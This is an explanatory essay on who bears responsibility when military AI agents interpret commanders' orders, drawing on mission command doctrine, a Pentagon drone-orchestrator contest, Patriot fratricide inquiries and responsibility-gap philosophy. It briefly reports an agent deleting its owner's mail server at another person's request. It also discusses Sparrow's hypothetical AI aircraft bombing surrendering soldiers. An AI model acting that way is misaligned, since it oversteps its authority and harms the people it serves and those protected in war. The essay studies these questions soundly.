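# Who is responsible when a military AI agent interprets an order instead of executing it literally

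## How an order reaches a machine and who fills in what it leaves out

A military AI agent is a software system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, sensors or vehicles. The newest agents run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so they can take orders in ordinary speech or writing. The person giving an order, usually a commander, rarely foresees every case. Where the wording allows more than one option, whoever carries out the order has to decide what it requires, and the power to make that decision is called interpretive discretion.

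Soldiers have always had some discretion in how they carry out orders, and armies have long-standing rules about who is responsible when a subordinate uses it badly. An AI agent takes over part of that discretion, but no court can try an AI agent. Lawyers, philosophers and officers disagree about who should be responsible for the result. They also disagree about a proposal to build agents that do only what the words of an order specify, so that responsibility stays with the person who gave the order.

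### What soldiers leave open on purpose

An order is an instruction from someone with the authority to give it to someone with a duty to obey. It names a task, normally with a place and a time, and may add limits on how to do it. People have long argued about how much more an order should contain. Under detailed command, the superior also prescribes the method, while under mission command, the superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* uses Russia's army as its example of detailed command and treats the two styles as ends of a spectrum, along which commanders should move as the mission requires. The article also criticises NATO's definition of mission command, "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution", for suggesting that a superior delegates only execution, which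 even a Russian commander does, when mission command also delegates decisions.

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command and control, traces the idea to the Prussian officers who reformed their army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. They had noticed that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The German drill regulations of 1888 made their approach official as Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics", and required leaders to adapt to the situation as they saw it, "even if their decisions violated previous guidance or directives". So in the tradition that most Western armies now claim, departing from the words of an order can be part of a subordinate's duty. American regulations of 1905 set a milder rule for drafting orders, which was that an order should contain whatever lies beyond the subordinate's own authority, "but nothing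 more".

Commanders judge how much freedom to leave subordinates in each operation. A river crossing may need tight control because many units have to coordinate their movements, while a pursuit benefits from initiative. The U.S. Army asks commanders to weigh factors including the level of risk, the rules of engagement, the subordinate's training, and the degree of "legal and ethical ambiguity".

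The commander's intent is a short statement meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine, which defines the intent as an expression of the operation's "purpose, method and end state" and holds that mission command is impossible without one. The purpose is the reason for the operation, the method is a broad idea of how the commander expects it to succeed, and the end state is the conditions that should hold afterward. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* recommends the same format and warns against statements several pages long, because readers struggle to find the purpose in them.

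Mission command assumes that commander and subordinate know something of each other. Commanders delegate according to their judgement of a subordinate's ability and experience, and the U.S. Army says trust grows slowly through shared training and hardship. John Boyd, an American air force colonel and strategist, likened the German idea of a mission to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to allow wide freedom in how to carry it out. People still misread one another under such contracts, but software cannot enter into one in any ordinary sense, and it is unclear how much of the doctrine carries over. Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" as a better standard for autonomous systems than human control. They ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, and for several of them answer "Yes and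 No".

### From a sentence to a moving vehicle

When an order-giver speaks to an agent, speech software turns the sound into text. The language model receives that text along with standing instructions from the developer and the armed force, a description of the situation drawn from maps and sensors, and a list of available tools with notes on their use. The model then generates a plan, which is an ordered list of sub-goals, and a command for the first sub-goal in a format that a vehicle or another program accepts. The result comes back as new data, which the model uses to generate the next command. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

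At least one commercial product works roughly this way. Scout AI, a defence company, describes its Fury orchestrator as an agent that reads each vehicle's documentation and writes structured instructions for that vehicle's software, without changing its flight or driving controls. When one aircraft identifies the target vehicle, Fury redirects the supporting systems and sets the sequence of follow-on actions while a human operator supervises. NextGen Defense adds that Fury verifies the mission plan before assigning roles, then monitors progress and adjusts tasks. This description comes largely from Scout AI and doesn't include how often Fury interprets orders correctly.

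The model interprets the order as it writes the plan, rather than in a separate stage of the cycle. Its interpretation depends on its training, the standing instructions and the rest of the input, so changing one line in the description of the terrain may lead to a different plan for the same order.

Suppose a commander tells an agent with several armed drones to "stop all military vehicles crossing the bridge before 0600" and says the purpose is to prevent resupply. This statement of intent is incomplete by the Australian standard because it gives no method or end state, but a hurried order may well look like this. It leaves the machine discretion at five points.

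Before any drone moves, someone or something has to decide what the words of the order refer to. There may be two bridges on the map. "Military vehicles" could mean vehicles that belong to an army, vehicles that look as if they do, or vehicles doing an army's work, and a hired lorry full of shells fits only the last meaning. "Before 0600" could apply to the stopping or the crossing. For a drone's camera, "military vehicle" also becomes a category in an image classifier with a confidence threshold, and an engineer probably chose that threshold months earlier. Some of the discretion that passes from the commander therefore goes to people who have never seen the bridge.

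The order also leaves "stop" undefined. It could mean blocking the road, firing a warning, disabling an engine or destroying the vehicle with its crew. The order doesn't distinguish vehicles bringing supplies in from empty ones driving out either, although probably only one direction matters, given its purpose.

An order may also leave conflicting aims unranked. A strike on the span could bring down a bridge that the commander's own force needs in the morning. Waiting for a clearer image lowers the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle but gives the right one more time to get through. A human subordinate would rank these aims using experience and knowledge of the commander. The agent ranks them according to its training and instructions, even if nobody wrote a ranking down.

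The agent also needs a rule for when to ask the commander what an order means. If it asks whenever it has a doubt, the commander will spend the night answering questions and save little work by delegating. But an agent that asks only when it can find no workable reading will settle nearly everything alone. Jamming makes this harder because it can keep a question from reaching the commander, and a drone that waits for an answer has in effect let the vehicle cross.

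Finally, the task needs an end point, which could be the time set in the order. But a supply column that arrives at 0604 defeats the order's purpose as much as one that arrives at 0556, so an agent working from that purpose has a reason to continue past the set time.

### The ambulance and the fuel lorry

Designers can respond to these openings in two broad ways. Under literal execution, the agent does only what the order's wording specifies, and stops or asks when the wording doesn't cover the situation. Under intent inference, the agent works out the purpose behind the order and acts on it, even when the wording conflicts with that purpose or doesn't cover the situation. At the bridge, the two designs would differ roughly as follows.

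| What the order leaves open | Literal execution | Intent inference |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicles count | Every vehicle that fits a stored definition of "military" | Every vehicle that seems to be supplying the enemy |
| How to stop them | A method named in the order or standing instructions; otherwise the agent asks | Whichever method best serves the purpose |
| Which aim gives way | A ranking fixed in advance; otherwise the agent asks | A ranking inferred from the purpose |
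| When to ask | When the words run out | When the purpose itself is in doubt |
| When the task ends | At 0600 | When resupply no longer looks likely |

Suppose two vehicles approach the bridge. The first is a military ambulance. The literal agent hits it because it belongs to an army and is crossing before six o'clock, even though international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, protects it as long as it is doing medical work. The second is a civilian fuel lorry. The literal agent lets it pass because the order's wording does not cover it, but the intent-inferring agent hits it because fuel is a supply and the commander wanted no resupply. The lorry seems to fall within the order's purpose, but the fuel could be for a hospital generator as easily as for tanks, and the words "prevent resupply" do not settle which.

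Both agents worked as designed, but the commander can object to either result with some justification. The commander can say "I never meant that" about the ambulance and "I never said that" about the lorry.

Any real deployment would be more complicated than this example. An armed force would presumably give its agents standing restrictions, including a ban on striking marked ambulances, and that ban would protect this ambulance if the drone's camera picked up the emblem. But the same software has to interpret the ban as well as the order. If mud covered the emblem, or the ambulance was carrying ammunition, the software would have to decide whether the ban still applied.

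Most workable designs probably lie between the ends of the scale. An agent might use an order's purpose to narrow its wording but never to widen it. It would let the ambulance through because an ambulance on medical duty resupplies nobody, and the lorry because the order never mentioned lorries. Another agent might give a back-brief, as human subordinates do, explaining before it acts how it understands the order and plans to carry it out, and then wait for approval. A fully literal agent may be impossible, because even the most rigid one has to decide whether a blurred shape on a camera is a military vehicle, which it cannot do from the order's wording alone.

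### The orchestrator prize

The United States is paying companies to build software for this job. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with awards of up to $100 million. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, is working with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a body for autonomous weapons within US Special Operations Command. They want software that can "translate a battlefield commander’s intent", given by voice, text or touch, into actions by vehicles from different makers. They want it because most drones need at least one trained operator each, and commanders cannot spare that many people.

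Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Autonomous Warfare Group, wants people to command in plain language "that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without menus or programming. Mission command also frames orders in terms of effects and priorities. Such an order states the intended result but leaves open much of how to achieve it, so entrants in the contest must build more than a voice-operated remote control.

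The sample orders in the contest guidance range more widely. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, one is to place craft one to five "in echelon left", a standard formation that a program can turn into positions with little room for choice. Another is to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to judge what counts as a threat. It also has to work out what to do once one crosses, because the order then lifts the instruction to wait without replacing it.

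The guidance requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent communications, and it may eventually have to run without any network connection. A related difficulty, according to Breaking Defense, is getting the software to adapt its plan to new information "without freezing up and asking the human for new instructions". These demands push designs towards inferring intent, since an agent that stops whenever its orders don't cover a situation would be of little use under jamming. The guidance also directs companies to show operators honestly how much contact they have and what the vehicles are doing by themselves, to prevent "false assumptions of control". That phrase suggests an expectation that operators will sometimes feel in command of vehicles that are acting alone.

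Donovan calls the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. Michael Dodd, then acting deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, said that the vehicles are nothing without the operator's intelligence and experience. Both were describing what the software should make possible, and neither addressed who is responsible if the operator's understanding turns out to be wrong. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes the aim as subordinating the drones "to a human, or at least to human judgment", and notes that the second phrase is closer to actual Pentagon policy on lethal autonomous weapons. The difference is considerable, because a person can exercise judgement by approving a mission hours before a strike and have no control over the strike itself.

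The contest began as a series of short trials, or sprints, over about six months, and a company had to pass each one to enter the next. Katrina Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* (Bloomberg, February 2026) that it had five phases, starting with software alone and moving to live vehicles. Later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing", and the last covers "launch to termination". Google told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing, although its submission had succeeded, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) links the decision to an internal ethics review.

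The programme was still running in late autumn. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), published on 19 November, relays a Pentagon announcement that the department had "advanced" the orchestrator and would publish the results when the challenge was complete. The announcement names no winner and gives no test scores, so ten months after the launch outsiders had no official results for judging how any entrant's software handles an ambiguous order.

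### Whether translating an order is already interpreting it

OpenAI's role in the contest bears directly on the question of discretion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported on 13 February that two defence companies in the contest had partnered with OpenAI. Two unnamed people told the reporters that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or holding targeting authority. Manson's later report gives stronger evidence for this limit, citing a submission document reviewed by Bloomberg in which OpenAI's contribution covers only the "mission control" element. OpenAI's spokesperson was less specific, saying that two partners had put the company's open-source technology in their bids and that OpenAI would ensure any use complied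 with its policy. There is therefore good evidence that one bid promised the limit. That evidence doesn't show what the software did in later phases, and Manson expected two of Elon Musk's companies, SpaceX and xAI, to work on the entire project.

Some defence officials would like this kind of limit to apply to everyone. Several people told Manson that it was important to confine generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling how drones behave. The proposal assumes that translation comes before the important decisions.

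How much translation adds to an order depends on how much the order leaves open and on what the digital instruction has to contain. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes an imagined encounter at sea in which a human authorises an attack on one contact, already labelled XRAY. The target is settled before the software receives the order, so translation adds almost nothing. The bridge order leaves more open. Suppose the drones accept instructions with fields for the class of target, the area, the start and end times, and the permitted effect. The commander's order supplies an end time and, if there is only one bridge, an area. It is vague about the class of target and doesn't specify whether to disable or destroy. Something has to fill those two fields. If the translating model enters "all military vehicles, destroy", it has interpreted the order, and the ambulance is now a target, although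 the model never operated a weapon. Software further along can follow that entry exactly, without making any choice of its own.

The translator might instead leave the doubtful fields blank. If the blanks go back to the commander, a person decides how to fill them. If they go on to the software that flies the drones, another machine decides, perhaps one from another company. Limiting an AI to translation therefore determines whose product comes near the weapon, but not who decides what the order means.

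The limit still has some value, because a translated order is a short, fixed text that an officer can read and correct before anything moves. Nobody can do the same with a stream of adjustments during a mission. That value depends on whether somebody does read the text, and on whether a line such as "all military vehicles" would make a tired officer think of ambulances.

### What it means to be responsible

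"Responsible" has at least three senses here. Anything that contributed to a harm is causally responsible for it, whether a person, a software fault or a fog bank. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame, which usually depends on what they knew, could have known and could control. A person is legally responsible if a rule makes them liable and the facts it requires can be proved. Someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. The commander's order helped to cause both strikes at the bridge, but that doesn't establish that the commander deserves blame for either or could be convicted.

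Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but "cannot delegate responsibility", and they remain solely responsible for what their subordinates do. Three paragraphs later, the same manual gives subordinates "both responsibility and authority" to fulfil the commander's intent. These statements can be compatible when the subordinates are human. A lieutenant who destroyed the fuel lorry would answer to the commander and perhaps to a court, and the commander would answer to superiors for the lieutenant. If an AI agent took the lieutenant's place, only the commander could answer for the destruction. As *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* observes, a court can convict and punish a fallible commander, but not a fallible robot.

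A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for someone to answer for it, but no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. An army can still decide that the commander answers for everything the agent does, so that everyone knows whom it will call to account. That decision does not establish that the commander could have foreseen how the agent would interpret the order, or that the commander's state of mind meets the definition of any crime.

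## The view that literal execution keeps responsibility with the order-giver

Naming a commander as answerable for an agent does not make the commander blameworthy for what it does. Defenders of literal execution think the commander can be blameworthy if the agent is designed to add nothing of its own to the order, because the commander has then made every choice that matters before the agent acts. On this view, the agent is an instrument like a rifle, and the commander is responsible for the result on the same terms as anyone else who fires a weapon.

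### Weapons as carriers of human decisions

Michael Robillard made the general argument in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (published online in 2017), partly in reply to Robert Sparrow's claim that fully autonomous weapons are wrong because they create a responsibility gap. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) restates it as a choice between two possibilities. If a weapon is a moral agent, able to guide itself by moral reasons, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and switching it off might even wrong it. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people in the causal chain, according to what they knew or should have known and how far they could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, Robillard accepts that nobody is to blame, but he treats the harm as an accident, morally no different from any other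 equipment failure. He rejects the idea that a machine could be autonomous enough to relieve people of responsibility without bearing any itself.

This argument doesn't depend on literal execution, so it would apply equally to an agent that inferred intent. It also spreads responsibility across programmers and users without singling out the commander. To conclude that responsibility stays with the order-giver, a defender must also claim that the machine leaves no choices to be made between the order and the result.

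In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory that needs only a person to press a button. When the factory follows its programmed sequence, Calderonio finds it reasonable to hold that person responsible for the car. In a second version, the robots find that a part is missing and redesign the car to work without it instead of halting. Calderonio writes that holding the same person wholly responsible now "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control the change. He still denies that the robots decided anything, since adapting was part of their program. A literal agent is meant to behave like the first factory, and to halt when a part is missing. But pressing a button involves little choice, and a worker who presses it has not chosen the car's brakes. The example supports the view only if the person who starts the machine also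 knows and accepts what it will do.

Nathan Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) tries to meet that condition and is the clearest recent defence of the tool view. Wood argues that people can control a weapon they can no longer reach after launch, because they limit it beforehand by choosing its range, payload, place and hours of operation, and targeting parameters. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them, and locates meaningful control in the policy loop. He calls a weapon used this way "will-extending", because its outputs carry out what its user wanted, and contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also thinks that responsible users will keep programs from being open-ended, which brings his position close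 to literal execution, although he is not writing about agents that take spoken orders. Robillard also names Susanne Burri and Steve Kershnar as holding views similar to his own.

Literal execution also makes a strike easier to investigate. An investigator can compare the agent's log with the text of the order and the definitions in force. If the log doesn't match them, the machine malfunctioned, and the inquiry turns to whoever built or maintained it. If it does match, the commander cannot claim that the agent misread the order. An agent that infers intent, however, can work properly and still settle on something the commander would have rejected.

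### A truck on a pedestal

The obvious difficulty is that words do not always settle a case. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was answering legal realists who, in his view, had looked so long at hard appeal cases that they underestimated how often rules give a plain answer. Hart thought judges have to use discretion in the penumbra, much as a legislator would.

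An agent that executes orders literally can handle cases in the penumbra by stopping to ask. The hired lorry full of shells is one such case, and the commander can settle it when asked. Hart's opponent, Lon Fuller, raised a harder case in *The Problem of Interpretation*, published alongside Hart's article in the *Harvard Law Review*. In his example, some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the ban should keep it out. Fuller held that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose.

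The ambulance at the bridge resembles Fuller's truck more than Hart's roller skates. The order's wording clearly covers it, so the agent has no cue to ask. Requiring the agent to stop when the wording is unclear therefore offers no protection in this case.

Defenders of the view can accept that nobody meant to hit the ambulance and still hold the order-giver responsible. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. People who know this have to keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines. Similarly, a commander who knows that an agent will apply "military vehicle" to every vehicle an army owns has to word orders with that in mind. Wood makes the same point with an office thermostat. If its owner forgets that a visiting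 colleague falls ill in the cold, the owner still controls the thermostat and is responsible for the lapse.

This reply has some merit. People can learn where a crude rule falls short, and the easier a bad result is to predict, the fairer it is to blame someone for not preventing it. An ambulance near a battlefield is an exception any officer should think of. The reply is weaker for less familiar exceptions, and a commander drafting an order in a hurry will not have a list of them.

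### Agreeing on the words beforehand

Fuller's claim is a bigger problem for this view if it holds for every rule. Even a plainly worded order would then require some interpretation, and "literal execution" would be a modest form of interpretation rather than an alternative to it. Language models make the worry concrete, since a model has to interpret even an instruction to stick to the words.

Hart argued that if people are to communicate at all, general words must have some standard instance "in which no doubts are felt". Matching a column of enemy tanks to the words "military vehicles" may count as interpretation, but it gives the agent hardly any discretion. The view can allow this kind of interpretation because it requires only that the agent have no choices worth arguing about.

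For less clear cases, the software can translate the order into a form with fixed fields and defined terms, which the commander corrects and signs before the agent acts. The signed form then becomes the order, and the commander has adopted any interpretation the software added. This seems to be the best reply available, but it changes what the view defends, because the agent executes the form literally and the plain-language order is only a quick way to fill it in. The signature also counts only if the commander knew what the terms covered.

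### Who writes the definitions

Someone has to define the terms in an order, such as the engineer who sets a classifier's threshold for "military vehicle". A literal agent depends on these definitions more than one that infers intent, because it can't fall back on the order's purpose when a definition turns out badly. Removing discretion from the agent therefore gives more of it to the people who wrote the definitions, who may have been planning for a different war.

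Robillard would not regard this as a loss, since the people who write definitions can be held responsible for them. He holds that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries out a set of decision procedures, and he would judge an autonomous weapon like any other institution. Wood returns some of the discretion to the battlefield by making the people who deploy a weapon responsible for its target parameters. The draft UN clause on mission parameters contains a similar idea. Both views keep responsibility with humans, but only Wood's keeps it with the order-giver, provided the order-giver actually sets the parameters or at least understands them.

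The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shows what can happen when the definitions come from elsewhere. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it began its descent. The Tornado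 did not reply to the battery's encrypted signal because its friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery could not use the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft shared, because nobody had loaded the codes.

The soldiers had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they saw little of the wider air picture. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They checked for a friend-or-foe reply, got none, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Board found that they had complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence.

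It concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, and listed them as one of several contributory factors, along with the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the Tornado's faulty equipment and the planning of air routes. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and said the battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement" (Caplin, 2004). The American investigation reached a similar view of the soldiers. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators found no negligence on the crew's part and that the authorities had neither charged nor disciplined anyone.

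The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified problems beyond the crew's actions. It found that the Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks but fit this war poorly, since coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control. It was also puzzled that the friend-or-foe system's poor performance, familiar from training exercises, had never drawn enough support to get the system properly fixed.

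The Patriot is an imperfect stand-in for a literal agent because it took no orders in plain language and soldiers made the decision to fire. But it did apply a stored description to whatever it detected, and it could not check whether that description was meant to cover a friendly aircraft returning home. The case favours the tool view in one respect. Because the system used fixed criteria, the Board could identify the decision that went wrong and say what should have been done instead. That would have been harder if a model had used its own judgement to classify the Tornado.

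The error they found, however, was in a definition, and the soldiers who acted on it had broken no rule. Everyone directly involved in the use of force could cite a procedure written by people who were not involved. The published summary does not name who wrote the criteria.

A defender can fairly answer that someone may have been responsible even if nobody was held to account. John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, provides some evidence for this. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls urging caution about the system's automatic mode in 1992, in conversations with its developers and in a working paper. The army had adapted that mode's engagement logic from Safeguard, a system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space, where mistaken identity was much less likely. Hawley calls the 2003 incidents accidents "waiting to happen".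 If he is right, some people in the army should have known better, and an inquiry applying Robillard's test would turn to them. This supports the claim that human beings were responsible, but it does little to show that literal execution keeps responsibility with the order-giver, because the fault lay largely in arrangements that the soldiers at the battery had inherited.

### An order nobody questioned

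A second Patriot accident in the same war is relevant to the worry that a literal agent will carry out an order that a human subordinate might have questioned. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators traced to electromagnetic interference. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires, and one of them destroyed a US Navy F-18.

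A gunner told to get ready would probably have got ready and waited for the next order. The automatic system did not wait, and it had no way to detect that the director meant less than the order would cause. An army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch, not for the order itself. Hawley thought even that was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. Informed people still disagreed about blame, even though the order-giver was known, the order was short and the system did what its settings dictated.

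The possibility of unlawful orders is a serious objection to fielding agents that execute orders literally, but a much weaker objection to the view that responsibility stays with the order-giver. A soldier whose superior tells him to shoot prisoners can refuse, whereas machines, as Calderonio observes, cannot object to an input. An army can program standing bans into an agent, but these catch only what its programmers anticipated. However, a commander who knowingly orders a massacre through a machine is more plainly responsible for it, because there is no obedient soldier to share the blame.

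Bad drafting is different, because the commander also learns from a subordinate's questions. A lieutenant at the bridge might ask whether the order includes ambulances. If the commander says yes, nobody can later doubt what the commander knew. If the lieutenant never asks, the commander may not have thought about ambulances, which would matter to a court trying to establish criminal intent. A literal agent doesn't ask questions when the wording is clear, so a careless commander may never realize what the order covers.

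### Whose name is on the order

A record can identify who gave an order without showing that this person is culpable for the result. Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, gives an example in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his soldiers to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. That established who had given the order, but whether he deserved blame is a harder question, because all the information he had pointed to the same conclusion.

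Governments can make rules to keep order-givers identifiable, but such rules do not settle who is culpable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force.

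In the bridge case, literal execution makes it easy to name the person responsible. The record contains the words "all military vehicles", the time and the commander who spoke them, and the log shows that the agent added no purpose of its own. Whether the commander is culpable depends on facts outside the order. If the commander's training had covered the agent's stored definition of "military vehicles", and the commander knew that it included ambulances unless an order excluded them, then the commander deserves blame for the strike even without wanting it, like Wood's operator who sends the anti-tank weapon over a building site. If the manual wrongly stated that the definition excluded medical vehicles, more of the blame falls on whoever wrote or approved the manual.

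The commander may not even have chosen the method of attack. The commander said "stop", and if the agent destroyed the ambulance because a standing instruction equated stopping with destroying, the officer who issued that instruction made part of the decision. Or the definition may have correctly excluded ambulances, but the camera missed an emblem covered in mud. If tests had shown that weakness, the people who fielded the agent without addressing it are partly responsible. If no reasonable test would have revealed it, Robillard would call the strike an accident, and the commander would not be to blame despite having given the order.

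## The view that intent inference leaves harms for which nobody answers

Some philosophers think that when an army chooses a weapon that can be expected to make unforeseeable strikes regularly, the resulting deaths fall into a responsibility gap. Robillard would call such strikes accidents. The case for a gap is stronger when the agent infers intent, because the commander no longer decides even what the order means.

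Their argument has four premises:

1. When a weapon wrongly kills someone, some person ought to answer for the death.
2. It is fair to blame people only for what they knew enough about and could control.
3. Some machines cause harm that no designer, owner or order-giver knew enough about or could control.
4. A machine cannot answer for the harm itself.

If all four premises are true, there will be some wrongful deaths for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias supplied the premises about control in 2004, writing about machines in general. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied them to war and added an argument against blaming the machine.

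### What an operating manual hands over

People usually blame a machine's operator for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias traces this practice to the operating manual. A manual specifies how the machine will behave in normal use, and so passes control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. An operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the behavior the manual describes. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. People who burn down their house with a candle are to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

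Matthias then describes two losses on Mars. In the first, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle by radio through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. In the second, the vehicle steers itself. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this information to judge the ground ahead. When this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can point out that no command sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its path based on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias expects such cases to become more common, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He doubts that society would agree to give up these machines.

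Matthias's point about the manual still applies to language models, although most don't learn in quite this way because their developers usually fix the model before anyone uses it. The manufacturer of a literal agent can list the agent's definitions in the manual, along with what it does with each. If the agent infers intent, the manufacturer can promise little more than that the agent will do what the commander probably wants. A commander who reads that learns almost nothing about what will happen to a fuel lorry. The manufacturer doesn't know either, because the result depends on an order and a battlefield that its engineers have never seen.

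The manual also distinguishes normal operation from malfunction, a line that is hard to draw when an agent infers intent. If the agent hits a lorry that the commander would have spared, it has misjudged the commander's wishes, but its makers built it to act on such judgements.

### A column of surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines that an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the machine made no targeting error and that there was no confusion in its orders. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that prisoners are a burden to guard, and a human pilot who did the same for those reasons would face a war crimes charge.

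Sparrow considers holding the programmers responsible instead, but gives two reasons against it. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. And if the machine's choices depend partly on its experience, it will make some that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

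Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commanding officer. The officer looks like a better candidate for blame because armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. In his view, this comparison fails once a weapon selects its own targets, because orders influence such a weapon but "do not determine" its actions.

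The remaining candidate is the machine, but holding it responsible would require being able to punish it. Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that people could take as seriously as human suffering. Such a machine would itself be a soldier, and sending it to be destroyed would defeat the purpose of building it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but aren't mature enough to answer for what they do. An army can still decide to blame the commanding officer, but it then risks punishing the officer for a choice he or she didn't control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer, and that armies should not use them.

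Sparrow accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that by their nature make this the typical result. He thinks that killing people when nobody can take responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

### When the commander does not know what the order was

Letting an agent interpret orders mainly strengthens the premise that nobody knew enough or had enough control. A commander using a literal agent may be unsure whether its camera will recognise an emblem, but can look up what the agent will treat as the order. If the agent infers intent, the commander is unsure about that too. Matthias holds that to be responsible, a person must know the relevant facts and choose among alternatives based on them. The commander at the bridge chose to prevent resupply but never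 considered destroying a civilian lorry, because the agent added that option later.

The commander's wishes are also only one influence on the agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents and lists several others, including the developer's standing instructions, text the model generates, sensor data and the output of other agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request and without the owner's knowledge. The paper asks whether the owner, the person who made the request, the organisation that deployed the agent or the company that trained the model should answer for the loss, and finds that current designs do not settle the question in principle or in practice. An army would presumably control more tightly who can give its agents orders, but it would still have to decide whose purpose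 prevails when a commander's order conflicts with a standing instruction.

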